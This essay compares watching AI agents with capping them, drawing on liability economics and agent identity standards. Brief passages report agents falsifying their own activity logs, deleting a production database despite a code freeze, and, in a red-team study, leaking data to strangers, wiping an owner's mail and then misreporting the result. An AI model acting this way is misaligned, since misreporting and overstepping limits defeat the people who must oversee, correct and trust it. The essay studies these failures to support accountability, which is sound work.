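# Visibility into AI agents as an alternative to hard caps

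## What it means to watch AI agents instead of limiting them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment interface, with little human direction. Companies already use agents for programming, customer service and routine office work. They can control agents in two broad ways, by setting limits in advance on what an agent may do or by making its actions visible so that someone can correct bad ones and take responsibility for them.

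Suppose a factory uses an AI agent to buy supplies for its workshop. At first, the payment system declines any spending above €2,000 a week, and the network blocks every site except the ordering pages of eight suppliers. A year later, the managers remove both limits. The agent may now buy from anyone, but each order identifies the buyer as an AI agent acting for the factory, and the company records what the agent searches for, compares and buys. Every Friday, the head of purchasing reviews that record, sends back what the workshop did not need and changes the agent's instructions. At the end of the month, she has to explain the bill.

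With a hard cap, the workshop never gets an urgent replacement pump that costs €2,600. If the agent is monitored but not capped, the pump arrives, but so do 400 boxes of gloves at €8 each when the workshop wanted only 40.

The two original rules are hard caps, which are limits set in advance on agents' autonomy, tools, spending, compute or numbers. They apply however well an agent has behaved. The later arrangement relies on visibility, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. The purpose of visibility here is accountability, meaning that an identifiable person or organisation must explain, repair and bear consequences for what an agent did. A conditional limit falls between a cap and mere watching. It takes effect only when monitoring detects a stated condition, such as a freeze on the agent's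 account after three orders for the same item in one day.

Even this one agent involves several parties. The developer builds the agent or the model inside it. The deployer runs the agent and offers it to customers, and the user, here the factory, gives it instructions. Service providers, such as the suppliers and the factory's bank, operate the websites, programming interfaces and other services the agent uses. One firm can fill more than one of these roles.

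### What a cap can fix

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A company can cap each separately. To cap autonomy, it fixes in advance how much a human must approve, which may be every action or, at a looser point on IMDA's scale, only critical steps such as deleting a database. It can also cap the agent's tools, which limits what the agent can reach at all. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, mentions whitelisted services, and the factory's eight suppliers are a whitelist of this kind.

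A spending cap can limit what an agent buys or what it costs to run. Running costs can surprise people. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that sets a spending ceiling before an agent starts work, cites an engineering organisation that used up its annual AI budget in four months. A compute cap limits processing power directly, for instance by ending every run after one hour of processor time. A cap on numbers limits how many agents may run at once, including sub-agents, which an agent starts to do parts of its task. Common law has a similar rule for human agents. As Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents*, it generally bars an agent from appointing a subagent unless the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, has signalled consent, or an emergency arises in which the agent cannot reach the principal.

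### The case for visibility

Chan and colleagues explain that testing before release cannot replace watching agents in use, because users seldom run the same system that the developer tested. Users and deployers train the model further on their own data, connect it to outside tools, and wrap it in scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and supplies it with memory and plans. Two agents built on the same model can therefore have different tools and prompts. For example, the people who tested the model behind the workshop agent did so without giving it access to the factory's payment card.

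"Visibility into AI Agents" describes five risks that make this gap matter. The first is malicious use, since a capable agent could carry out a harmful project from end to end for someone who lacks the expertise. The second is overreliance and disempowerment, where people and institutions depend on agents for high-stakes work, fail to notice malfunctions and find it too disruptive to switch the agents off. Third, delayed and diffuse impacts appear late or only in aggregate, as when an agent that screens, interviews and hires for a company builds a bias into its workforce over years. Fourth, multi-agent risks arise from interactions between systems that may each look harmless, such as the feedback between trading algorithms in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Fifth, sub-agents add points of failure, and stopping the first agent may leave them running.

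Caps do little against some of these risks. A biased hiring agent can stay within its permissions in every decision, so a limit on its tools or spending would miss the bias, which only someone who compares many decisions over time can see. With malicious use, caps may help more than monitoring, because the user who should answer for the agent is trying to avoid notice.

Chan and colleagues assess three measures. An agent identifier shows the other parties to an interaction that an AI agent is involved, or which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or a service provider can flag or stop it. An activity log stores selected inputs, outputs and actions, so that investigators can later work out what happened and whose choices led to it. The paper concentrates on deployers, who can already see the inputs and outputs of the agents they run.

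In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues say they do not advocate implementing their measures immediately, and they ask for more research on how the measures would work and what damage they might do. If an agent acts for a person in much of their life, information about the agent is close to information about the person, and a government or a company could abuse it. If banks and shops served only agents from approved deployers, users would have to accept those deployers' terms. Chan and colleagues also do not think visibility is sufficient by itself, since people whom an agent harms may know exactly what it did and still have no power to intervene. In a blog post of the same name, Chan adds that someone needs a working process for acting on the information, and that delay could be harmful.

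### From seeing to answering

That last reservation matters most to anyone who wants to drop a cap. Visibility produces accountability only if someone observes what the agent did, attributes it to a particular agent and the people behind it, judges whether it was wrong, and then corrects it or penalises whoever is responsible.

The head of purchasing sees the glove order in the record, traces it to the workshop agent and a colleague's instruction to "keep plenty in stock", decides that four hundred boxes is a mistake, and sends most of them back. Each step can fail separately. If the record omits the order, she never looks. If two departments run agents on one account, she cannot tell whose instruction to change. If nobody has settled how many boxes count as "plenty", she has no basis for calling the order wrong. And if she lacks the authority to change the instruction, the agent will order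 another four hundred next week. If each of the four steps worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole process would work about two times out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

There is some evidence of failure at every link, though it is uneven. On observation, *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI and who answers for it, cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found unapproved agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough at best. The same paper reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs. A falsified log is worse than a missing one because a reviewer may trust it. Firms also have a reason not to monitor closely. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a company with minimal monitoring can plausibly claim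 ignorance, whereas rigorous monitoring removes that excuse and creates a duty to intervene.

Attribution is difficult because several parties are involved. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how it will eventually be used, and a user who knows the use may never hear of those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues, following the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, hold that coherent accountability requires one party to have both knowledge and control at the same time, but with agents the two are often split between companies.

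An agent's decisions are hard to judge when there is no standard to compare them with. Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online shop. A reviewer can read every decision it made and still not know whether a better manager would have decided differently. Asking the agent doesn't solve this, because, as Reed and colleagues note, a model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not be true.

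The threat of consequences does not, by default, deter AI agents as it does human employees. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares an agent with a scientist whom an institute sends to rescue a failed computer simulation. The scientist knows that a reckless shortcut could affect their own future, so they are more careful from the start. When an agent takes the shortcut, the consequences fall on the people around it. Kolt similarly argues that fines and prison do not deter AI agents because agents do not by default value money or liberty. Deterrence therefore has to target a person who can change what the agent does. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) does not count a developer's control panel as accountability unless users, auditors and affected outsiders can connect it to authority, evidence and remedy.

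### Limits that watch, and watching that limits

In practice, monitoring and hard caps overlap a good deal. Chan and colleagues suggest that when monitoring flags an unusually large transaction, the deployer could pause the agent until it has verified the user's approval, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. If the factory had used this kind of conditional limit at €2,000, the pump would have gone through after a phone call and the gloves probably would not have. The threshold is the same as in the old hard cap, but an order that reaches it is held for approval instead of being blocked outright.

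Caps also depend on watching, because someone has to check that the software enforces them. *Bounded Loops*, which sets out to prove that its spending bounds hold, reports that its own software lacked the enforcement, although everything an operator could inspect was correct. Asking which test fails if the enforcement code is deleted would have exposed the gap, but the developers did not ask until they had finished their proofs. The error cost nothing because the software was running only a demonstration. In live use, comparing the bill with the ceiling would have revealed the error only after the money was spent.

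The same paper cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, an order to leave such systems alone. The agent had acknowledged the order, but nothing in the software enforced it. A manager who read the agent's instructions might well have mistaken the order for a hard cap.

Ordinary legal practice combines the approaches too. *Who Can Say No?* notes that a power of attorney is a written document that names a person, sets limits and lets the grantor take the power back. The paper claims that control handed to an AI agent today meets none of these conditions, which is too sweeping for an agent with a working spending ceiling. The comparison is still useful, because a lawyer would not offer a client a document with only the name or only the limits.

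### The argument over caps

The simplest complaint against caps is that they stop useful actions along with harmful ones, as with the pump. The loss is easy to overlook because an order the agent never placed leaves no invoice. People also set caps when they know least. If tests before release miss what users and tools add, then a cap chosen before release is based on the same incomplete information, and the factory's €2,000 was a guess. IMDA concedes that organisations cannot anticipate every risk upfront and recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring. Kolt cites an older comparison by the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel that illustrates the general case: the law deters bank robbery with penalties and does not search everyone who walks into a bank.

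Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* for a categorical limit set in advance. They sort systems into five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a fully autonomous agent that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. At the fifth, an agent can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. They examine fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, and conclude that risks to people grow as users cede more control. They grant that autonomy can bring benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, but find no clear benefit at the top level that would justify its harms.

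The paper's support comes from a review of research, product marketing and news reports, and it does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The line is also hard to draw. Coding assistants that write and run programs are now common, so the distinction depends on the words "beyond predefined constraints", and someone has to define those constraints and check that they hold. In early 2025, the paper reported that technology companies were holding back agents that could buy things unaided, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. That danger remains, but the voluntary cap had ended by mid-2026, when IMDA could point to commerce protocols for agents from OpenAI, Alipay and Google.

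Their argument has force even without the top level. Visibility alone allows accountability only after a harm has happened, so it does not prevent the first one. Defenders of visibility can reply that people learn from the first harm and prevent the second. Reed and colleagues doubt this because agents choose their means afresh each time, so a single breach offers little insight into whether the same service will do it again. Closer supervision helps only up to a point. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that supervising an agent closely as it works defeats the autonomy for which people deploy it, while loose review afterwards misses failures that build up across many steps. It proposes that the person in charge set the terms of the agent's conduct before work starts and refine them through inspection, though it acknowledges that deployed systems do not seem to meet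 its requirements yet.

A cap limits losses even when nobody has foreseen their cause, which watching alone cannot do. The managers can return four hundred boxes of gloves by courier, but they may never recover a payment to a fraudulent seller. The cap they dropped would have limited that loss to €2,000 a week.

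## Which actions can be left to accountability after the fact

When the workshop agent orders too many gloves, the factory pays for them, so its managers have good reason to prevent a repeat. They have less reason when the loss falls on someone else. Suppose the agent, while asking for quotes, sends one supplier's confidential price list to a rival. The supplier loses business, but the factory loses nothing unless someone makes it pay. The first step in sorting agents' actions is therefore to ask whether the people behind the agent would take enough care if they expected to be held responsible for the harm.

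*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling the risk of accidents: liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, and safety regulation, in which an authority prescribes precautions in advance. Visibility into AI agents supports liability, because victims can only sue someone they can find. A hard cap that a regulator or a bank imposes on other people's agents works like safety regulation.

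Leaving an action to liability does not rule out caps, since a deployer that expects to pay for harm may well set its own spending limit. But the deployer chooses that limit and can raise it when something urgent comes up, such as a broken pump.

### Four factors

Shavell identifies four factors that decide whether regulation or liability after the fact works better: whether the regulator or the parties know more about the risk, whether the party that caused the harm can pay for it, whether that party might not be sued, and what each system costs to administer.

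Liability usually makes better use of firms' knowledge than rules do. A regulator who writes a rule has to work out which precautions are worth their cost, whereas a court that makes firms pay regardless of fault only has to measure the harm that occurred and can leave that judgement to the firm. The head of purchasing, unlike a regulator, knows what an urgent pump is worth to the workshop. But with agents, this advantage covers only part of the risk, because the user and the developer each have some of the relevant knowledge. A public institute that has tested many models may know better than the factory how often the underlying model gives away confidential data.

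Ability to pay matters because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Economists call a party "judgment-proof" when its assets are less than the damages it might owe. Agents are likely to make this more common, since a company with two employees can now run software that handles payments for thousands of customers. The harm the company could cause grows with its number of customers, even if its assets stay small.

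A firm can also avoid being sued. The victim may not know that anyone harmed them or who did it, or a lawyer may cost more than the loss. The supplier in the example might notice only that a competitor has started to undercut it. Agent identifiers and activity logs help mainly by making it less likely that a firm avoids a lawsuit.

Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because courts and lawyers do nothing until harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time. The savings are large when harm is rare, but they shrink with agents. Software can enforce a spending cap at almost no cost per payment, so the cap's main drawback is that it blocks some useful purchases. And if victims need activity logs to prove their case, deployers have to keep those logs whether or not anything goes wrong.

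Shavell concludes that societies have, broadly, chosen sensibly in leaving the typical private wrong mainly to liability and directly constraining activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that using both approaches is generally better than using either alone. Because regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes escape paying, each approach by itself leaves too much risk or leads to the wrong precautions.

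*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives more weight to rules set in advance because courts make mistakes. Firms that cannot predict when they will lose a case may avoid useful activities. Contrary to the usual complaint about caps, a safety standard can then encourage activity if firms that comply with it face lower penalties or none. For example, a hospital's lawyers might veto a scheduling agent while nobody knows what a court would count as careful supervision, but accept it once a clear limit protects the hospital from claims. The argument requires an authority that can learn in advance how risky each firm is, which is hard when agents' tools and instructions change every month.

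### How much visibility a penalty needs

Ability to pay and escape from suit fit into a short calculation. Let h be the harm, p the probability that the victim identifies the firm and a court holds it liable, and D the amount the firm then has to pay. A firm that causes the harm expects to pay p × D. It will weigh the harm as heavily as its own losses only if p × D is at least h, which means

D ≥ h/p.

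Suppose a small firm with $3 million in assets uses an agent to handle payments for clients, and an error would cost the clients $2 million. If victims succeed in one case out of four, p is 0.25 and the penalty has to be $8 million. The firm can lose at most $3 million, so its expected payment is $750,000, well under half of the harm. If identifiers and logs raise p to 0.8, a penalty of $2.5 million is enough, and the firm can pay it.

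The difference affects what the firm does before any accident. If a checking system costs $30,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of the error from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, it prevents $40,000 of expected harm a year (2 per cent of $2 million), so it is worth buying. But at p = 0.25 it saves the firm only $15,000 a year in expected penalties, and a firm that cares only about money won't buy it. At p = 0.8, with the $2.5 million penalty, it saves the firm the full $40,000.

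For this firm, the threshold is a p of two thirds, where the required penalty equals its assets. That threshold is hard to meet, since p would fall just short of it even if each of the four steps from observation to penalty worked nine times out of ten. The values of 0.25 and 0.8 are invented for the example, and real ones will differ greatly between, say, a misdirected bank transfer and a leaked document.

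Liability can also fall short even when the firm has the money to pay, because ordinary damages only compensate the victim. A court that finds the firm liable for a $2 million loss will normally award $2 million, so at p = 0.8 the firm expects to pay $1.6 million. Punitive damages or a fine must supply the remaining incentive, and whoever sets the amount needs an estimate of how many similar cases were never traced. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability in full and adding a tax to make up for the cases in which injurers escape suit. For the payment firm at p = 0.8, with a 3 per cent chance of an error, the missing fifth of the expected harm is $12,000 a year. But the authority has to estimate risk in advance to set the tax, and it will miss some of the things that affect risk, such as how well this particular firm checks its agent.

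### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

If the same agent handled much larger accounts, where an error would cost $50 million, the penalty would have to be $50 million even if victims identified the firm every time. The firm would still have only $3 million, so it would bear 6 per cent of the harm. The checking system would now prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, but the firm would pay no more than $60,000 for it. Better visibility would not raise that amount, because p is already 1.

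Rearranging the condition shows that accountability alone is enough only when the possible harm is at most p multiplied by the firm's assets. With $3 million in assets and p = 0.8, the limit is $2.4 million. A bank could therefore cap the total that the firm's agent can move before human review at $2.4 million, and leave decisions below that cap to the firm. The cap would rise if the firm became richer or easier to hold liable. Managers also fear for their careers and, in serious cases, prosecution, so the calculation somewhat understates their caution, but that fear would have to be very strong to make up for the missing $47 million.

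Compulsory insurance is a partial answer. A firm with few assets has little reason to buy cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that bankruptcy would otherwise spare it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. That person faces an expected liability of only $1,000 if uninsured. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the person takes more of the risk into account when deciding whether to go ahead. Insurance can also encourage care if the insurer can observe it. Cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100 in expected liability, but it takes $500 off the premium for the insured person.

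Insurance tends to make people less careful if the insurer cannot observe how careful they are. Their premium stays the same whatever they do, and the insurer pays for much of the harm. Paying the premium also leaves them with less to lose. After paying $10,000 for cover, the person in the example has at most $90,000 at stake. Shavell finds that requiring a minimum level of assets, which excludes poorer parties, may then be better than requiring insurance. Either requirement can exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm, so he finds that the best asset requirement is lower than the full harm, and that the best insurance requirement may be too.

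Visibility becomes useful again here because the insurer needs it. If victims always succeeded in their claims, full cover for the payment firm would cost about $1.5 million a year at a 3 per cent risk and $500,000 at 1 per cent. An insurer could offer the lower price if it could confirm from the firm's logs that the checking system was running, and the firm would pay $30,000 to save $1 million. Even so, a $500,000 premium might drive a firm of this size out of the business.

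Shavell's model assumes competitive insurers with no administrative costs, and individuals instead of companies, though he expects many of its results to carry over. With AI agents, insurers also have little claims history for estimating the risk, and thousands of deployers may rely on the same model, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims in a week. An insurer might reasonably respond by requiring caps as a condition of cover.

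### Penalties for people, not for agents

Accountability after the fact assumes that penalties influence behaviour, but penalties do not deter an AI agent. The lawyers Rees Davies and Perriment (2026) give the example of an employee at a payment company who pauses over a new customer because the customer's answers do not quite match the documents. No procedure requires the employee to pause, but the employee can imagine the consequences. They argue that an agent shows only the restraint that someone specified in advance.

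Developers could try to build agents that value their own money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who replies that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. An agent that wanted to keep its savings would have a reason to favour itself over the user. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, since agents frequently cause harm through incompetence. For example, a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation does not need a stronger motive.

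The penalty is meant for the people behind the agent. The law already holds employers liable for much of what their employees do, partly because employers have more money and partly because they can train, equip and supervise their staff. The same reasoning applies to agents when someone has comparable means of control. The developer can change the model's training and testing, the deployer can choose its tools and permissions, and the user can write clearer instructions. Penalties can also reduce mistakes caused by incompetence. A retailer that has to honour its agent's mistaken promises will soon give the agent the correct policy or send refund requests to a person.

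Owners may have limited control over their agents. Rees Davies and Perriment describe a February 2026 study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and direct control of computer systems. Agents ran commands and disclosed data for people who had no connection with their owners. One gave out a social security number after first refusing to. When a stranger asked another agent to delete a single email, it reset its whole mail installation and destroyed its owner's correspondence. It then reported that the email was gone, although a copy remained on the provider's server.

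The researchers were trying to provoke failures, and the agents had unrestricted access to their systems, so we cannot infer from these cases how often ordinary agents behave this way. The cases do suggest that an owner has weak control over an agent's judgement. The owner has much stronger control over its access, because an agent without permission to reset the mail system cannot do so, however badly it misreads a request. A deployer that expects to pay for harm will therefore often limit what the agent can reach. Rees Davies and Perriment recommend giving an agent the equivalent of a company credit card, with a spending limit, permitted categories, an expiry date and a named holder. They point out that defining the deployer's exposure beforehand is cheaper than arguing about it later.

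Liability can work even when a deployer has no way to make an agent safer, because the deployer can still decide not to use it. A company that has to pay for the harm its agent causes will switch off an agent that saves it $50,000 a year but causes $80,000 a year in expected harm to others. But the company has to know roughly how large the harm is, and a new deployer may not.

Shared responsibility weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the $30,000 checking system would prevent $40,000 of expected harm, and the law splits liability equally between developer and deployer. Each would save only $20,000 in liability, so neither would buy the system alone. They could agree to share the cost, which is realistic for two large companies with lawyers but less so for a developer with a million small customers. A court could also put the whole loss on the party that failed to take proper care,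 but it would first need to know what proper care means for each party.

### Six actions

The table applies these factors to six actions, assuming that the agents have ordinary commercial tools and their deployers keep basic logs. It leaves out how fast the harm occurs and whether anyone can undo it, either of which can rule out accountability for an action that otherwise looks suitable. In the waterworks example, a high chance of being caught is not enough because the start-up would have almost no money to pay the townspeople, even though they would all know whom to sue.

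| Agent's action | Who knows most about the risk | Can the responsible party pay? | Will it face a claim? | Cost of settling the matter afterwards | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop agent orders 400 boxes of gloves instead of 40 | The factory | Yes, and it bears the loss itself | No claim is necessary | A return shipment | Accountability |
| A large retailer's agent promises a customer a refund that company policy excludes | The retailer | Yes | Probably, since the customer has the conversation and the retailer's name | Low if the retailer handles complaints well | Accountability |
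| An employer's agent rejects qualified applicants because of their age | The employer and developer, if they compare many decisions | Usually | Seldom, since applicants do not see how others fared | High, because proof requires statistics | Accountability only if outsiders can audit the decisions |
| The $3 million firm's agent sends clients' money to the wrong accounts | The firm, with its bank | Only up to its assets | Usually, if bank records identify the agent's deployer | Moderate | A cap on total payments ($2.4 million at p = 0.8), with accountability below it |
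| A two-person start-up's agent changes the chemical dosing at a town's waterworks | The waterworks and its regulator | No | Yes | Very high, with many injured people | A hard cap: the agent may recommend a change but cannot make it |
| An anonymous user's agent sends false invoices to thousands of small businesses | The user | Unknown | Rarely | High compared with each victim's loss | Limits that email and payment providers impose |

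## How an agent identifies itself

Finding the firm behind a harmful agent depends first on whether the shop or bank dealing with the agent knows which one it is. Often it doesn't, because many agents log in with an employee's password or with an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service and that several programs may share. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, cites a survey in which 45.6 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9 per cent treated agents as having an identity of their own. If the workshop agent orders through the factory's ordinary account, the supplier can't tell its orders from those of the purchasing staff.

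### Three design choices

Chan and colleagues first ask which outputs should carry an agent identifier. The format of the output limits the options. An image can carry a watermark, which a hostile user may easily remove, while a request to a website can carry a line in its header, the part that describes the sender and the content. The designer can also choose which outputs to mark by their importance, for instance every purchase but only those requests for computing power above a certain size. The workshop agent should clearly identify itself when it orders something. Whether it should also do so when it reads a catalogue depends on whether suppliers want to control how often agents load their pages.

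Someone also has to decide who can see the identifier. When the agent pays for a pump, the bank, the supplier and the company that runs the payment interface could each be given access. If more of them can see it, more can report a fault, but they also learn more about the factory. A supplier who knows that software is buying, and that no human will look at the price until Friday, may be tempted to charge more. Chan and colleagues add that other agents may also need to see identifiers for anyone to detect problems between agents.

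The remaining choice is how specific the identifier should be. A customer who wants to know whether they are chatting with a person only needs a notice that an AI agent is present. An investigator who must find out which of a retailer's 200 agents promised a refund needs each agent to have its own identifier. Even "one agent" can be ambiguous. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. If a factory runs ten copies and one receives a bad instruction, an investigator who has only the software's identifier must treat all ten as suspect.

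### The agent card

The identifier can be as short as a serial number. Chan and colleagues call the additional information attached to it an "agent card" and single out three kinds. Information about the underlying system includes test results, past incidents and training methods, which a service provider can use to reject agents that fall below its security standard. Information about the specific agent includes its tools, permissions and goals, and whether a user or another agent started it. The card can also list the people and companies involved, such as the user, the developers and the compute provider. A regulator who receives reports of a financial scam could match the identifier in the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

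The workshop agent's card might list its model version, the result of a security test, its permission to buy parts and the deployer's contact details. Suppliers should not see its current instructions, because a seller who read "replace the pump today, up to €3,000" would know to charge €3,000. A regulator might need to see those instructions after an accident.

Simpler cards already exist. In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card listing its name, address, skills and login requirements. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, proposes a card on which an agent's operator states its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Otsuka and colleagues point out that A2A operators write their own cards. Operators can sign a card to show that nobody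 has altered it, but no third party confirms its contents. A supplier who reads that an agent passed a security test should therefore look for the tester's signature as well as the operator's.

### Headers, signatures and credentials

The weakest form of identification is the User-Agent header, a line that browsers and bots send and in which anyone can put any name. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft standard from engineers at Cloudflare and Google, that some honest agents can't set this line freely, because they work through an ordinary browser and must identify themselves as that browser for pages to display correctly. Internet addresses are not much better, because agents often run on rented cloud servers and the address may lead only to the cloud company.

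A signed request is stronger evidence of identity than a name alone. The sender computes a signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An impostor who knows only the agent's name cannot produce a valid signature. But the supplier still doesn't know whether the factory allowed the agent to buy anything.

An agent acting for someone needs a delegated credential, which records who authorised it, for what and for how long. These credentials are usually based on OAuth, the standard that people use to let one app into their account on another without giving it their password. Otsuka and colleagues describe "on-behalf-of" tokens that keep the user's identity and the agent's identity in separate fields. If a company's agent instead reused the head of purchasing's token, a supplier's records would show that she had placed the order herself. CIBA, a scheme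 related to OAuth, lets the agent ask her for further approvals as they come up, which she can grant on her phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of actions agents take, which is a good reason to reserve it for large or unusual ones.

An international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, "traceable identity", is essentially this strongest form. Under this principle, agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers and credentials that have a defined scope, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred by the agent. Other parties should be able to verify whom they are dealing with, attribute actions afterwards and intervene when an agent malfunctions. Developers should also signal material changes to the model so that deployers can have the agent's identity confirmed again.

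### One order for a pump

In the example of the €2,600 pump, the deployer creates a pair of keys for the workshop agent on Monday. It gives the agent's software access to the private key and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website. The factory's login system then issues a credential that allows the agent to buy one pump for the factory, for at most €3,000, before 17:00. Using a technique called DPoP, the system ties the credential to another key that the agent's software holds, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it.

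When the agent places the order, its software signs selected parts of the request. The draft by Meunier and Major requires these to include the supplier's site, the address of the key directory, the time of signing and an expiry time. It recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours, but five minutes would be plenty for a purchase. The draft does not require the agent to sign the contents of the request, because most automated traffic only reads pages. This is a serious omission for purchases, because unless the software also signs a digest, a short code computed from the contents, the same signature is valid for 40 boxes of gloves and for 400. If the factory and the supplier later disagreed about the quantity, the signature would not show which of them was right.

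The supplier's server fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature and its expiry time. It must accept that key only for the address that published it, or it could attribute one operator's request to another. Then it checks that the factory's system issued the credential, that the credential covers a pump at this price, and that it is not yet 17:00. The signed-request draft specifies none of these permission checks, so the supplier must also support OAuth and decide whether to trust the factory's login system. If every check passes, the supplier ships the pump and keeps the signed order.

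On Wednesday at 9:00, the deployer learns that someone has copied the private signing key. The deployer deletes the matching public key from the directory and publishes a new one. But suppliers save copies of the directory to avoid fetching it for every request, and in the draft's example a copy remains valid for 24 hours. A supplier who fetched the directory at 8:59 could accept forged signatures until 8:59 on Thursday. The draft has no revocation mechanism, so the deployer cannot use the protocol to warn suppliers sooner.

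With CAEP, a protocol for security alerts, the issuer can withdraw credentials faster by notifying services as soon as it cancels an agent's access. Suppliers that haven't subscribed to the alerts may keep accepting the credential until it expires at 17:00, so the factory should choose a short validity period. The expiry time is in effect a hard cap within a system whose main purpose is visibility.

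### Adding a sub-agent

The pump also has to be delivered. The workshop agent passes this job to a shipping company's freight agent, which books a truck with a carrier. The carrier needs to know more than the freight agent's name, because if the truck goes to the wrong town, somebody has to be able to trace the booking back through the workshop agent to the factory. The table shows what each credential would have to contain.

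| What the credential records | Workshop agent | Freight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original authority | The factory | The factory |
| Agents in the chain | Workshop agent | Workshop agent, then freight agent |
| Permission | Buy one pump for up to €3,000 | Book one delivery to the factory for up to €200 |
| Valid until | 17:00 | 16:00 |
| Related task | Pump order | Pump order, delivery |
| Proof | Signature of the factory's system | The same signature, plus the workshop agent's for the new step |

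Each step may narrow the permission but never widen it. If the freight agent tries to spend €500, the carrier should be able to see from the credential alone that this exceeds the limit the workshop agent passed on. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft from an individual contributor, explains why ordinary tokens can't guarantee this. Their permissions are usually fixed at issue, and often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later agent from exceeding an earlier one's authority, so a carrier at another company has to trust the issuer to enforce it.

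According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single delegation well, but no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain verify the delegation back to the original person. Companies also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. A carrier's software cannot determine whether "book freight" falls within "buy spare parts" unless someone has defined both. Real chains are more complicated because some services use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to a proposal for IETF work on auditing agents, asked for guidance on these mixed chains.

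An agent can also start a sub-agent without telling anyone. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for detecting when this had happened. If the sub-agent uses its parent's credential, the carrier sees one agent where there are two, and the factory may not know which one to stop. A deployer that cannot trace its sub-agents still has good reason to cap their number, or to ban them for payments.

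### Standards in late 2026

The IETF made Meunier and Major's draft on signed requests a working-group document on 1 September 2026, so a group of engineers is now developing it towards a standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests using the published signature standard that the draft builds on.

Workload identity, which gives a certificate to each running program, is more mature. In SPIFFE, the best-known system, software checks properties of a program, such as where it runs and which container image it came from, before issuing the certificate. This can distinguish one running copy of an agent from another, but it does not specify what the program may do. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production and report that the payments company Block uses it together with OAuth. They rate OAuth, A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools,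 as only partial solutions. A draft called AIMS would combine workload identity with OAuth for agents, but its section on security considerations was still a placeholder when they reviewed it in April 2026.

Work on tracing delegation has barely started. In May, Kühlewind requested an exploratory session at the IETF in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), arguing that agents acting across many services make auditing and accountability harder. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan reports that a session of that name took place at its November meeting in San Francisco. A related proposal, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to make it possible to reconstruct the whole chain from a user's intent to the final action, even when delegation changes partway through. Exploratory sessions usually come before a working group, so companies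 that need long delegation chains soon will have to agree on their own format.

At the same meeting, the groups responsible for OAuth and workload identity jointly discussed the difference between software and its running copies. The US standards institute NIST has a separate programme on agent identity.

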